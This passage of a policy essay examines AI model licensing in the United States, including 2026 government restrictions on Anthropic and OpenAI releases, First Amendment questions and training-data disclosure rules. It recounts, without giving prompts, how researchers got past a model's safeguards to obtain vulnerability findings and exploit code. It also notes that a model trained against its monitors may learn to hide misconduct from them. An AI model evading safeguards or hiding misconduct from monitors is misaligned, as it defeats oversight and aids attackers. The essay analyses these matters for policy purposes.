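When Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, Americans for Prosperity called the proposal a "regulatory moat". The group argued that OpenAI already had billions of dollars to spend on compliance, while a start-up with a better product might avoid growing large enough to need a licence. Lyons does not doubt Altman's sincerity, but he quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that regulation "has often been sought because of the inconvenience of competition". He adds that companies that have to standardise their products to satisfy a regulator have fewer ways to compete.

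The burden of paperwork depends on the amount of computation above which a developer needs a licence. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. If an application cost $5 million in tests and paperwork, it would add less than 4 per cent to the cost of that run, but about 36 per cent to the cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations. A high threshold therefore removes much of the objection about paperwork, because a company that can afford to train a covered model can also afford to apply.

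Waiting for a licence is a greater burden for newcomers than for established developers. An established developer can keep selling its older models while the agency reviews the next one. A start-up with a single model has nothing else to sell, and if it spends $20 million a month, a three-month review costs it $60 million, twelve times the cost of the application. Quick decisions would help small developers more than lower fees would.

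Open models make the conflict between safety and competition harder to avoid. They increase competition among developers, as the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues, and a start-up can build on one without paying for frontier training. But the argument from irreversible harm applies most strongly to published weights, so a licensing agency would probably refuse open releases most often. Companies that sell access to closed models would benefit from those refusals.

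There is some evidence that the leading developers see their interests this way. When Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open models in July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not at first sign it, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google joined days later, after their absence had attracted attention. This is only weak evidence of self-interest, because the letter concerned a possible ban on open models, not licensing, and a company might also have stayed away for safety reasons. A rule can also help an incumbent and still prevent harm, and a legislator has to weigh both effects whatever the company's motives.

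### Gains for foreign developers

Americans for Prosperity also warned that licensing would let China narrow the American lead. Sexton's scheme would cover any laboratory that releases a frontier model in the United States, so a Chinese company would also need approval to sell access to Americans. The Chinese company would still have an advantage in other countries, where it could sell a new model while its American competitor waited for approval. Americans could also still download the weights of foreign models.

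Just Security, a national-security law journal, argues that export controls, which limit what American companies may sell abroad, may "buy time" but cannot decide who leads in AI when developers around the world share and adapt open models. Domestic licences have a similar limit. If a foreign model with a comparable ability appears six months after an American regulator refuses a licence, the refusal has prevented at most six months of harm from that ability. Those months could be valuable for cybersecurity if defenders used the American model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. For this reason, Sexton wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first. Six months would achieve less against a biological weapon, because defences may take years to build.

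Mark and Scher argue that approval rules could even strengthen American competitiveness by keeping valuable technology from rivals. This is plausible for a licence that requires a developer to protect its weights from theft or stops it from publishing them. Licensing does not help much with hosted models, because foreign competitors cannot simply copy them from the developer's servers.

### Refusal as a political weapon

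A company that needs officials' permission to earn revenue has good reason to please them. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, describes how China came to require such permission. From 2022 the Chinese government made internet platforms register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public AI services. Officials then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values", so registration became licensing. Loesel fears that an American agency might begin by asking about cyber weapons and end by asking a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy".

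China is a one-party state without independent courts, so we can learn little from its example about how far an American agency would go. An American case is better evidence. In early 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The company had refused to let the Department of War use its Claude model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and had defended its position in public. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after taking two of the three measures.

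That case was about government business and did not involve a licence. It shows that officials may use their powers against a critic and that a court can stop them, though here judgment came six months after the first measures. Retaliation might be harder to expose if officials refused a critic a licence. The judge in this case could rely on officials' public statements and actions, whereas a licensing official could cite a disappointing test result without mentioning politics.

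Sexton admits that a future administration could "weaponize" control over releases. He replies that a government veto "is already the status quo", because the executive branch restricted models in 2026 without a licensing law. A statute could at least require published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal. Private auditors could somewhat reduce the White House's influence over the decision, though he worries that auditors paid by developers would approve whatever their clients wanted.

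A licensing statute would reduce officials' discretion only if it also limited their other powers. Beier and MacCarthy support licensing but warn that an administration with unrestricted export-control powers "will inevitably ignore the new federal framework". In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) calls for clear limits on government's power to punish AI companies, a power he says endangers protected expression. Supporters and opponents of licensing could agree on such limits, and the FRONTIER Act already contains one for emergency restrictions.

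### When a licence restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule or order that stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. A licence to release software could be a prior restraint if the software counts as speech or if people need it to speak. A court would also ask whether Congress had authorised the scheme. Mark and Scher think the scheme would need a new statute, because judges expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great national importance.

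Software can be speech, depending on what people use it for. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed a State Department licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the decision binds nobody, because the court later withdrew its opinion and the government settled. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected. In 2001 a third applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked DVDs but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

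Rozenshtein argues that weights have a much weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read, and their main use is to instruct a machine. Paradis (2024) disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He sees the weights as an encoded collection of speech that reflects the developer's choice of training material, much as a newspaper reflects its editor's choice of articles. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He thinks it is irrelevant that people cannot read the numbers, since they cannot read the etchings on a compact disc either.

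Rozenshtein's argument is stronger than Paradis's when a licence concerns dangerous abilities. An agency that refuses to license a model because the model can break into networks is objecting to what the weights do, regardless of any view of the world they may encode. Paradis's argument would be far stronger against an agency that objected to the Fox News model's opinions.

A ruling on printable guns has since moved the law in Rozenshtein's direction. New Jersey restricted the distribution of files for 3D-printing guns, and Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, sued. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it had not shown that its code was expressive. It then asked the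 Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the ruling conflicts with the 2000 decision. A developer challenging a licence might therefore fare differently in different parts of the country.

Even if weights are not speech, the people who use a model may have First Amendment rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the Constitution protects a model's outputs, partly because people have a right to receive information. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this argument, reasoning that the government could not ban a video game just because its machine code is unreadable, and that blocking the use of an AI model might raise the same problem. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein describe models as tools for expression, which deserve some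 protection but less than speech itself. They compare a safety rule to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies.

If a court found that a licence restricted speech, the next issue would be the reason for refusal. A rule that applies regardless of topic or opinion has to be substantially related to an important public interest. This test is called intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, which applies to rules that single out certain content, government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In practice, Harrow's case might go one of three ways:

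- If the agency refused Harrow's model because it had taken over four simulated networks, the refusal would concern what the model can do. Intermediate scrutiny would probably apply, and government would have a good chance of winning.
- If the model had written instructions for a biological weapon, a court might treat the refusal as a restriction on content. Mark and Scher think government could still win, because the Supreme Court in 2010 upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack.
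- If the agency objected to the model's political opinions, it would almost certainly lose.

Mark and Scher suggest basing the tests on safety frameworks that companies already use, to show that a rule is narrow enough. That might help the government in court, but it would also make the largest developers' own practices part of the licence, which critics of incumbent protection want to avoid.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state board could require films to be approved before cinemas showed them only if the system had safeguards against censorship. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film, any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and the court must rule promptly. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act do not follow this pattern, since the developer has to bring the lawsuit. That would be a serious defect if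 a court treated a model like a film, but would matter much less if it regarded the order as content-neutral, because the Supreme Court does not require these safeguards for content-neutral rules. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. This seems sensible, since a prompt hearing would also protect developers from political refusals and long delays.

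A requirement to get permission before publishing research would be much harder to defend. A scientific paper is plainly speech, and Mark and Scher call an order against publishing one a classic prior restraint. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test from that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

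The government has met that standard at least once, in a lower court. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. The government had known for decades what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher doubt that predictions about AI would be enough, and think officials would need hard evidence of the danger.

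A law requiring a licence to run an experiment would be easier to defend constitutionally than one requiring a licence to publish the results. Training a model on thousands of chips is mostly conduct rather than speech, and government could regulate it for the same kinds of reasons it regulates work with dangerous pathogens. But if a university laboratory discovered how to train a model with a tenth of the compute, an official who wanted to keep the method secret would have to meet a standard close to the Pentagon Papers test.

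## How the United States came to control releases without a licensing law

Over about three months in 2026, while Congress was still debating whether to create a licence, the Trump administration began to decide which models companies could release and who could use them. It did this through an executive order, an export-control letter and a request to one company.

### From a disclosure to an executive order

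In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and withheld it from the public for that reason. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that this leaves public safety to the discretion of a few executives.

On 4 May, Hatheway recounts, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of new models before release. Under one option, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence and cyber officials would oversee the review, but would not necessarily have the power to block a release. The next day CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All of them are voluntary. The two earlier agreements gave government testers access to major models before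 and after release but did not provide for public reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Officials' power to go further was in doubt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) found it unclear what legal authority would let the President require vetting, but argued that existing powers allowed voluntary tests through CAISI.

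On paper, President Trump chose a voluntary system. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA would use the benchmark to decide which systems count as covered. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

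The time limit applies only to release to the trusted partners. If Harrow, the imaginary developer, hands over its model on 1 March, it can pass the model to those partners by 31 March, but the order sets no date by which the public may have it.

The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer stops officials from citing the section as authority for a licence, but not from using other laws, because a later clause preserves all existing agency powers. A developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, since the order creates no legally enforceable rights.

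### The export-control letter

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards by attacking them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

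At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its central demand: "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

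The letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company then tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the restriction denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

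The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology, and another to tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

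A harder problem for Commerce is that a customer who uses a model over the internet may not receive an export. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply, that access may give away some of the technology because foreign laboratories can train their own models on an American model's answers. However, export rules do not treat sharing a program's object code (the form that a computer runs) with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison makes Commerce's position look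 weak. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce dropped the requirement a week later.

Anthropic negotiated the return of its models. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with official testers and computing power for their research. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

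### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but made it available to only about 20 organisations. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials the models' abilities before the launch and that they had asked it to start small. It agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, but added that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI assessed the model as below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the list of approved organisations was secret and nobody could apply to join it. Reports emerged on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

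*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) notes that before the request to OpenAI, people had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The request is good evidence of a wider policy, but it does not show why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. Hostility to Anthropic may have played a part, and timing may have too, because Fable 5 was already on sale when officials acted and GPT-5.6 was not.

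The voluntary framework was meant to replace these improvised steps. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

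On 1 September the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for records under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. In early November, however, the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of the start of December, no later development had been reported.

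The public may also be learning less from government tests than before. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites reports that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

### Is this a licence?

The June letter meets the definition of a licence, but only for giving foreign nationals access to two models. Anthropic could not lawfully give them access without a permit, and Commerce could turn down its application. No law required a permit to serve Americans, but in practice the licence covered all users because Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreign nationals.

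OpenAI, by contrast, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request, and no known rule would have made a wider launch unlawful. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models. This was informal licensing, in which officials controlled a release through the possibility that they would use other powers.

| Feature | Anthropic, 12 June | OpenAI, 26 June | Voluntary framework |
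|---|---|---|---|
| Need for permission | Yes, an export licence | In practice | Not according to the order |
| Unlawful to go ahead without it | Yes, for foreign nationals | No known prohibition | No |
| Power to refuse or withdraw | Yes | In practice | Only under other laws |
| Published criteria | None | None | None |
| Deadline | None | None | 30 days of early access, with no limit on later stages |
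| Reasons | Legal grounds, but no details of the danger | No public explanation of the decision | Unknown |
| Appeal | No clear procedure; a customer went to court | No order to appeal against | Order creates no enforceable rights |

The safeguards in the last four rows are not part of the definition. A system with secret criteria and no appeal is still a licensing system, though a bad one. But without these safeguards, a developer cannot find out in advance what would satisfy officials and has little chance of proving that they made a mistake.

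Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers would learn from a published benchmark which abilities the government fears most, and developers might train models for the test. De Mooy notes that the government has long handled this problem in export rules by publishing a threshold, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by naming the kinds of cyber ability that trigger a review. They could certainly publish how long reviews last and how they end.

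### How the administration and its critics describe it

The administration maintains that the system is voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the American lead in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, defended the June letter at a House hearing in July. He testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that, unlike an ordinary licence application, such a letter did not need review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

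Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. That is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme, because an official has publicly told developers what may happen if they decline to take part.

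Critics with different politics agree in describing the system as licensing. Dean Ball, who served for a time in the Trump administration, called the order an involuntary licensing scheme when the President signed it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. Steptoe reports that he could not tell whether the action against Anthropic was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery".

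Adam Conner reaches a similar conclusion from the left in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to secret control by one person. The President could, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back a company that competes with one his family had invested in. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders could not easily find out because the list of approved organisations is secret.

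The Cato Institute usually opposes licensing, but Londoño (2026), writing for the institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, calls the informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". He considers drug-style approval a bad way to govern AI, but thinks it would at least give decisions technical grounds and public reasons, and allow appeals.

### What the episode implies for formal licensing

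Opponents of licensing can reasonably cite June as an example of how officials use control over releases. Officials disabled a product with very many users. By Anthropic's account, they had described their evidence only verbally, and it concerned a weakness that gave attackers little they didn't already have. A statute would not improve a licensing agency's judgement if the agency had equally poor evidence.

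Conner and Londoño instead want Congress to legislate. Conner would let the President restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps allow Congress to override the restriction. Anthropic, although it was the company harmed, repeated its call for a statutory power to block unsafe releases.

The episode is better evidence for passing a statute than for rejecting all government control, because most of the faults were procedural and Congress could correct them. But a statute would also have to limit officials' other powers. Even the FRONTIER Act's limit on emergency restrictions might not apply to an export-control letter that cited foreign military intelligence instead of catastrophic risk.

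A pre-release licence might not have prevented the dispute. Government testers had worked with Anthropic before Fable 5 went on sale, so an agency might well have approved it on 9 June and learned of Amazon's findings afterwards. The agency would then have needed a rule for deciding when a newly found jailbreak justifies withdrawing a licence, which neither Commerce nor the industry had.

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a system for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first two criteria. An agency could use such scores to justify a quick repair without a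 shutdown, but it should not let developers choose the scores that trigger a recall.

The June events provide almost no evidence about whether licensing prevents harm. Nobody has shown that the restriction stopped an attack, or that attackers would have caused damage with Fable 5 if it had stayed on sale. The events do show that a shutdown hurts many people besides the developer, including defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

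### Did disclosure lead to the restriction?

Anthropic disclosed a dangerous ability in April and had to withdraw its best models in June. Someone who accepts the deterrence claim might take this as a warning to every developer that if they report what their tests find, the government may stop them from selling the product.

Part of that reading is plausible. Conner traces the executive order to the Mythos announcement, which also gave officials a reason to take an interest in whatever Anthropic released next. But Amazon's work on the safeguards prompted the directive more directly. The directive came when officials learned of that work, two months after the announcement and three days after the launch of Fable 5. The administration had also been in conflict with Anthropic since February, so it might have responded more mildly to the same finding about another company's model.

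Skipping its own tests would not have protected Anthropic either. Fable 5 was on public sale, and outsiders could look for flaws in it whether or not Anthropic had looked first. A company that doesn't test its model has no bad results in its files, but the model has the same abilities and someone else may discover them.

Disclosure and restriction were more closely linked for GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed officials what its models could do, and they asked it to limit the launch. If OpenAI had shown them nothing, officials might have let the launch proceed, or they might have sent a letter like the one Anthropic received. OpenAI waited about 12 days for clearance, while Anthropic had both models switched off for most of 18 days and had to negotiate their return. A developer comparing the two could conclude that showing officials its results early is less disruptive, but it would have no similar reason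 to publish them.

As far as public accounts show, neither restriction was based on test results that a disclosure law forced a developer to reveal. The two cases support only one part of the deterrence claim, that an unfavourable finding can lead to government action that hurts the developer. They do not show that developers responded by testing less. Anthropic promised more testing, but it did so when it needed the government's goodwill. To detect deterrence, a researcher would need to know which tests developers planned and then dropped, which companies rarely publish.

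The effect on outside testers may be larger. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and takes part in Project Glasswing. After its researchers found a way past one safeguard, Amazon's customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Other companies might now report similar flaws only to the developer, or decide not to look for them.

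## Should developers have to reveal how they train models?

Several disclosure rules cover how a developer trained a model rather than how the model performed in tests. The deterrence problem is milder with these rules. A developer can decide not to run a safety test, but it cannot train a model without choosing data, chips and methods, so it already has most of the information it would have to disclose. It might still keep poor records of where its data came from to have less to report.

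People who want developers to reveal how they train models may want them to disclose the sources of their data, the amount of computation they use, their training techniques, the behaviour they are aiming for, or their use of AI to build the next model.

### Who would use the information

Most of the law on this so far concerns training data. Copyright owners want to know whether a developer used their work without paying, and other people want to know whether it used their personal information. Disclosure would also let researchers look for gaps that cause bias, as when a medical model learns almost entirely from American hospital records. They could also check for benchmark contamination, where the training data include a test's questions and answers, so a high score reflects memory instead of ability. In a July court brief, a group of AI researchers and two non-profit organisations gave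 contamination as one reason for disclosure, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

Training compute is the most useful figure for officials, because legal thresholds depend on it. By January 2024, the Commerce Department had begun requiring companies to report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters under an executive order from President Biden. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September (Mayer Brown, 2024), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Outsiders can often estimate training compute themselves, so publishing the exact number would reveal fairly little. For example, if journalists learn that a developer ran 100,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they can calculate a total of about 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

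Training techniques include how a developer mixes and orders its data and which answers it rewards. Competitors would benefit most from a full account of these techniques, while safety researchers need much less detail. For example, researchers would want to know whether the developer trained the model against the same monitors meant to catch its misconduct, because the model may then have learned to hide misconduct from them.

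Some developers already publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. If a model refuses a lawful request, a user can check the document to see whether the developer intended the refusal or made a mistake. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that developers be more open about these documents, among other things.

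Information about how developers use AI to build AI would mainly serve as a warning. If models were doing most of a company's research, AI abilities might improve faster than officials could revise their rules, perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing.

### The rules on training data

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers any generative AI system released since January 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover. Developers must identify the sources or owners of their datasets, describe the kinds of data they contain and give their size, although a range is enough for a dataset that keeps changing. They must say whether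 they bought or licensed the data, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. They must also explain how they cleaned the data, when they collected them and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

The law has no size threshold, so it applies to a two-person start-up as well as to OpenAI. It exempts only some systems for security, aviation and national defence. It sets no penalty of its own. A committee of the state legislature expected the authorities to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition, and the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

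The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. A developer that collects material from the web must list the top 10 per cent of the domains it used, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies may list fewer. A photographer could therefore find out whether a developer had copied a large stock-photo site, but not whether it had copied a particular picture. The template is much vaguer about quantity, and one band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

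European law already requires developers to publish information about their training data, but not about their methods. They must document their training techniques, main design choices and compute, and give this documentation to the AI Office in confidence on request. California's law does not cover compute, and the only training technique it covers is data processing.

### What developers have published

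In its California summary, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into a few broad categories. According to Popular AI, these include public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The company says it began collecting the data around 2018. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also lists broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

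Neither summary is very informative. A photographer who reads OpenAI's summary learns that the company used public material, which most people would have guessed. A customer cannot use it to compare two OpenAI models, because it covers them all together. The European list of domains is more useful because readers can check the names on it.

Companies have some reason to stay vague until a court decides how much detail AB 2013 requires. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI posted its summary the day after suing to block the law. The company said the summary revealed no trade secrets, but it told the court that full compliance would require more. The non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply. That suggests developers can live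 with the law, though perhaps only because they can satisfy it by disclosing so little.

### Do the data rules serve their aims?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three common failures of disclosure rules. A law may require the wrong information for its purpose (the specification gap), officials may be unable to check what companies publish (the enforcement gap), or publication may change nothing (the impact gap).

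A disclosure rule can require documents about a dataset or access to the data itself. California's AB 2013 requires only documents. Access could mean seeing the whole dataset, seeing part of it, or getting a yes-or-no answer about whether it contains a given item. The yes-or-no answer is the most useful for someone who wants to know about one work. Suppose a photographer has 200 pictures in a dataset of 5 billion images. If the developer published a random sample of a million images, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance that any of the 200 appeared in it. A search tool that gave yes-or-no answers could find them without revealing the rest of the dataset.

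Such a tool would also help researchers look for test questions in the training data. But Shen and colleagues note that a match does not prove that the developer copied a particular source, because a short or common passage may appear in many places.

To check a model for bias, a researcher would want samples of the training data and proportions, such as how much of the medical text came from each country. A developer can comply with AB 2013 by describing the kinds of data without giving these proportions. Researchers could use such a description to identify possible biases, but not to measure them.

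The enforcement gap may be harder to close. An outsider can sometimes show that a developer used an item it did not list, by getting the model to reproduce the item. But a model can memorise a passage and never repeat it, so failure to reproduce a passage proves very little. Showing that a list is complete is even harder, because an investigator has to guess what is missing before testing for it. Shen and colleagues think consumers, data workers or vendors who know that a statement is false may have to prompt the checks.

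In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material for its AI. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs had lawyers and a judge who could order Meta to produce evidence, which someone reading a summary of training data on a website does not have.

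The impact gap depends on who reads the summaries. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people neither understand compulsory disclosures nor find them useful. This is a strong objection if AB 2013 is meant to guide shoppers, since few people will choose a chatbot by reading about its datasets. It is weaker if the main readers are lawyers, journalists and researchers. For example, a copyright owner who recognises an archive in a summary can sue and then obtain the details in court.

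The summaries California requires are probably most useful to specialists, but the xAI case shows that the state's best legal defence of them is that they help ordinary consumers choose a product.

### Trade secrets, rivals and foreign states

Almost any information can be a trade secret in American law if a company keeps it confidential and it is valuable because others do not know it. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives examples ranging from model weights to knowledge of what does not work.

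xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. Whether that is plausible depends on the detail. Suppose that Harrow, the imaginary developer, spends $20 million on experiments and discovers that a little-known archive of engineering drawings makes its model much better at design. If Harrow has to name the archive, a competitor can license it the following week without paying for the experiments. If Harrow only has to mention "licensed technical documents", the competitor learns almost nothing, and neither does the owner of a drawing that Harrow used without permission. More detail makes a summary more useful to copyright owners and more costly to the developer at the same time.

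Disclosing training techniques carries the greatest risk of helping foreign states. A laboratory that cannot buy enough advanced chips would gain more from a method that halves the compute needed for training than from a list of websites used as training data. Anything a developer publishes for American readers also reaches its competitors in China, and nobody can take it back. Confidential filing reduces this risk but does not remove it, because an agency that holds every leading developer's methods would attract spies.

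An exemption for trade secrets can leave the public with a document that contains little useful information. Hattingh criticised four state bills on safety plans because they let developers remove whatever they considered secret, with no procedure for challenging the removal. He proposes requiring developers to publish a secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and allowing the state attorney general to contest redactions. Legislators could use the same procedure for training data, but the case for it would be weaker because the public interest in most datasets has nothing to do with catastrophe.

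### When forced publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property. If Harrow wanted to challenge a disclosure law on this ground, the argument would have four steps:

1. Harrow identifies a particular secret, such as the engineering archive, and shows that it has kept the secret and that rivals would value it.
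2. It shows that the law would force it to publish the secret, which would destroy the secret's value.
3. It shows that it had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it spent its money.
4. If it succeeds, government may still be able to require publication, provided that Harrow can obtain compensation.

The third step decided the Monsanto case. The company had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, some of it while the law guaranteed confidentiality. The Court held that publishing the data submitted under that guarantee would be a taking. Data submitted after Congress changed the law was not protected, because Monsanto knew that the agency might publish it.

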